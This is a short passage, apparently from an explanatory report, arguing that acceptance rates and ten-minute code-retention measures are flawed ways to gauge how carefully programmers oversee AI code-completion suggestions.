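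Editor versions at that company tend to correspond to versions of the underlying AI model, so the first clue may partly reflect how good the suggestions were. The second clue suggests that some developers habitually accept suggestions and others habitually refuse them. The logs that Jiang and colleagues describe include how long each suggestion took, whether the developer accepted it, and how they changed it afterwards, but not whether the code was correct.

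An acceptance rate is a poor measure of how well people oversee AI. Suppose two teams each receive 100 suggestions, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and each team accepts 50% of them. The first team checks carefully and accepts 49 sound suggestions and one faulty one. The second team chooses at random and accepts about 40 sound suggestions and 10 faulty ones.

The study in which programmers labeled their own recordings proposes a better measure, the amount of accepted code still in place after, say, ten minutes. This allows for people who accept first and check later. But code with an unnoticed flaw also stays in place, so the measure counts it as a good suggestion.
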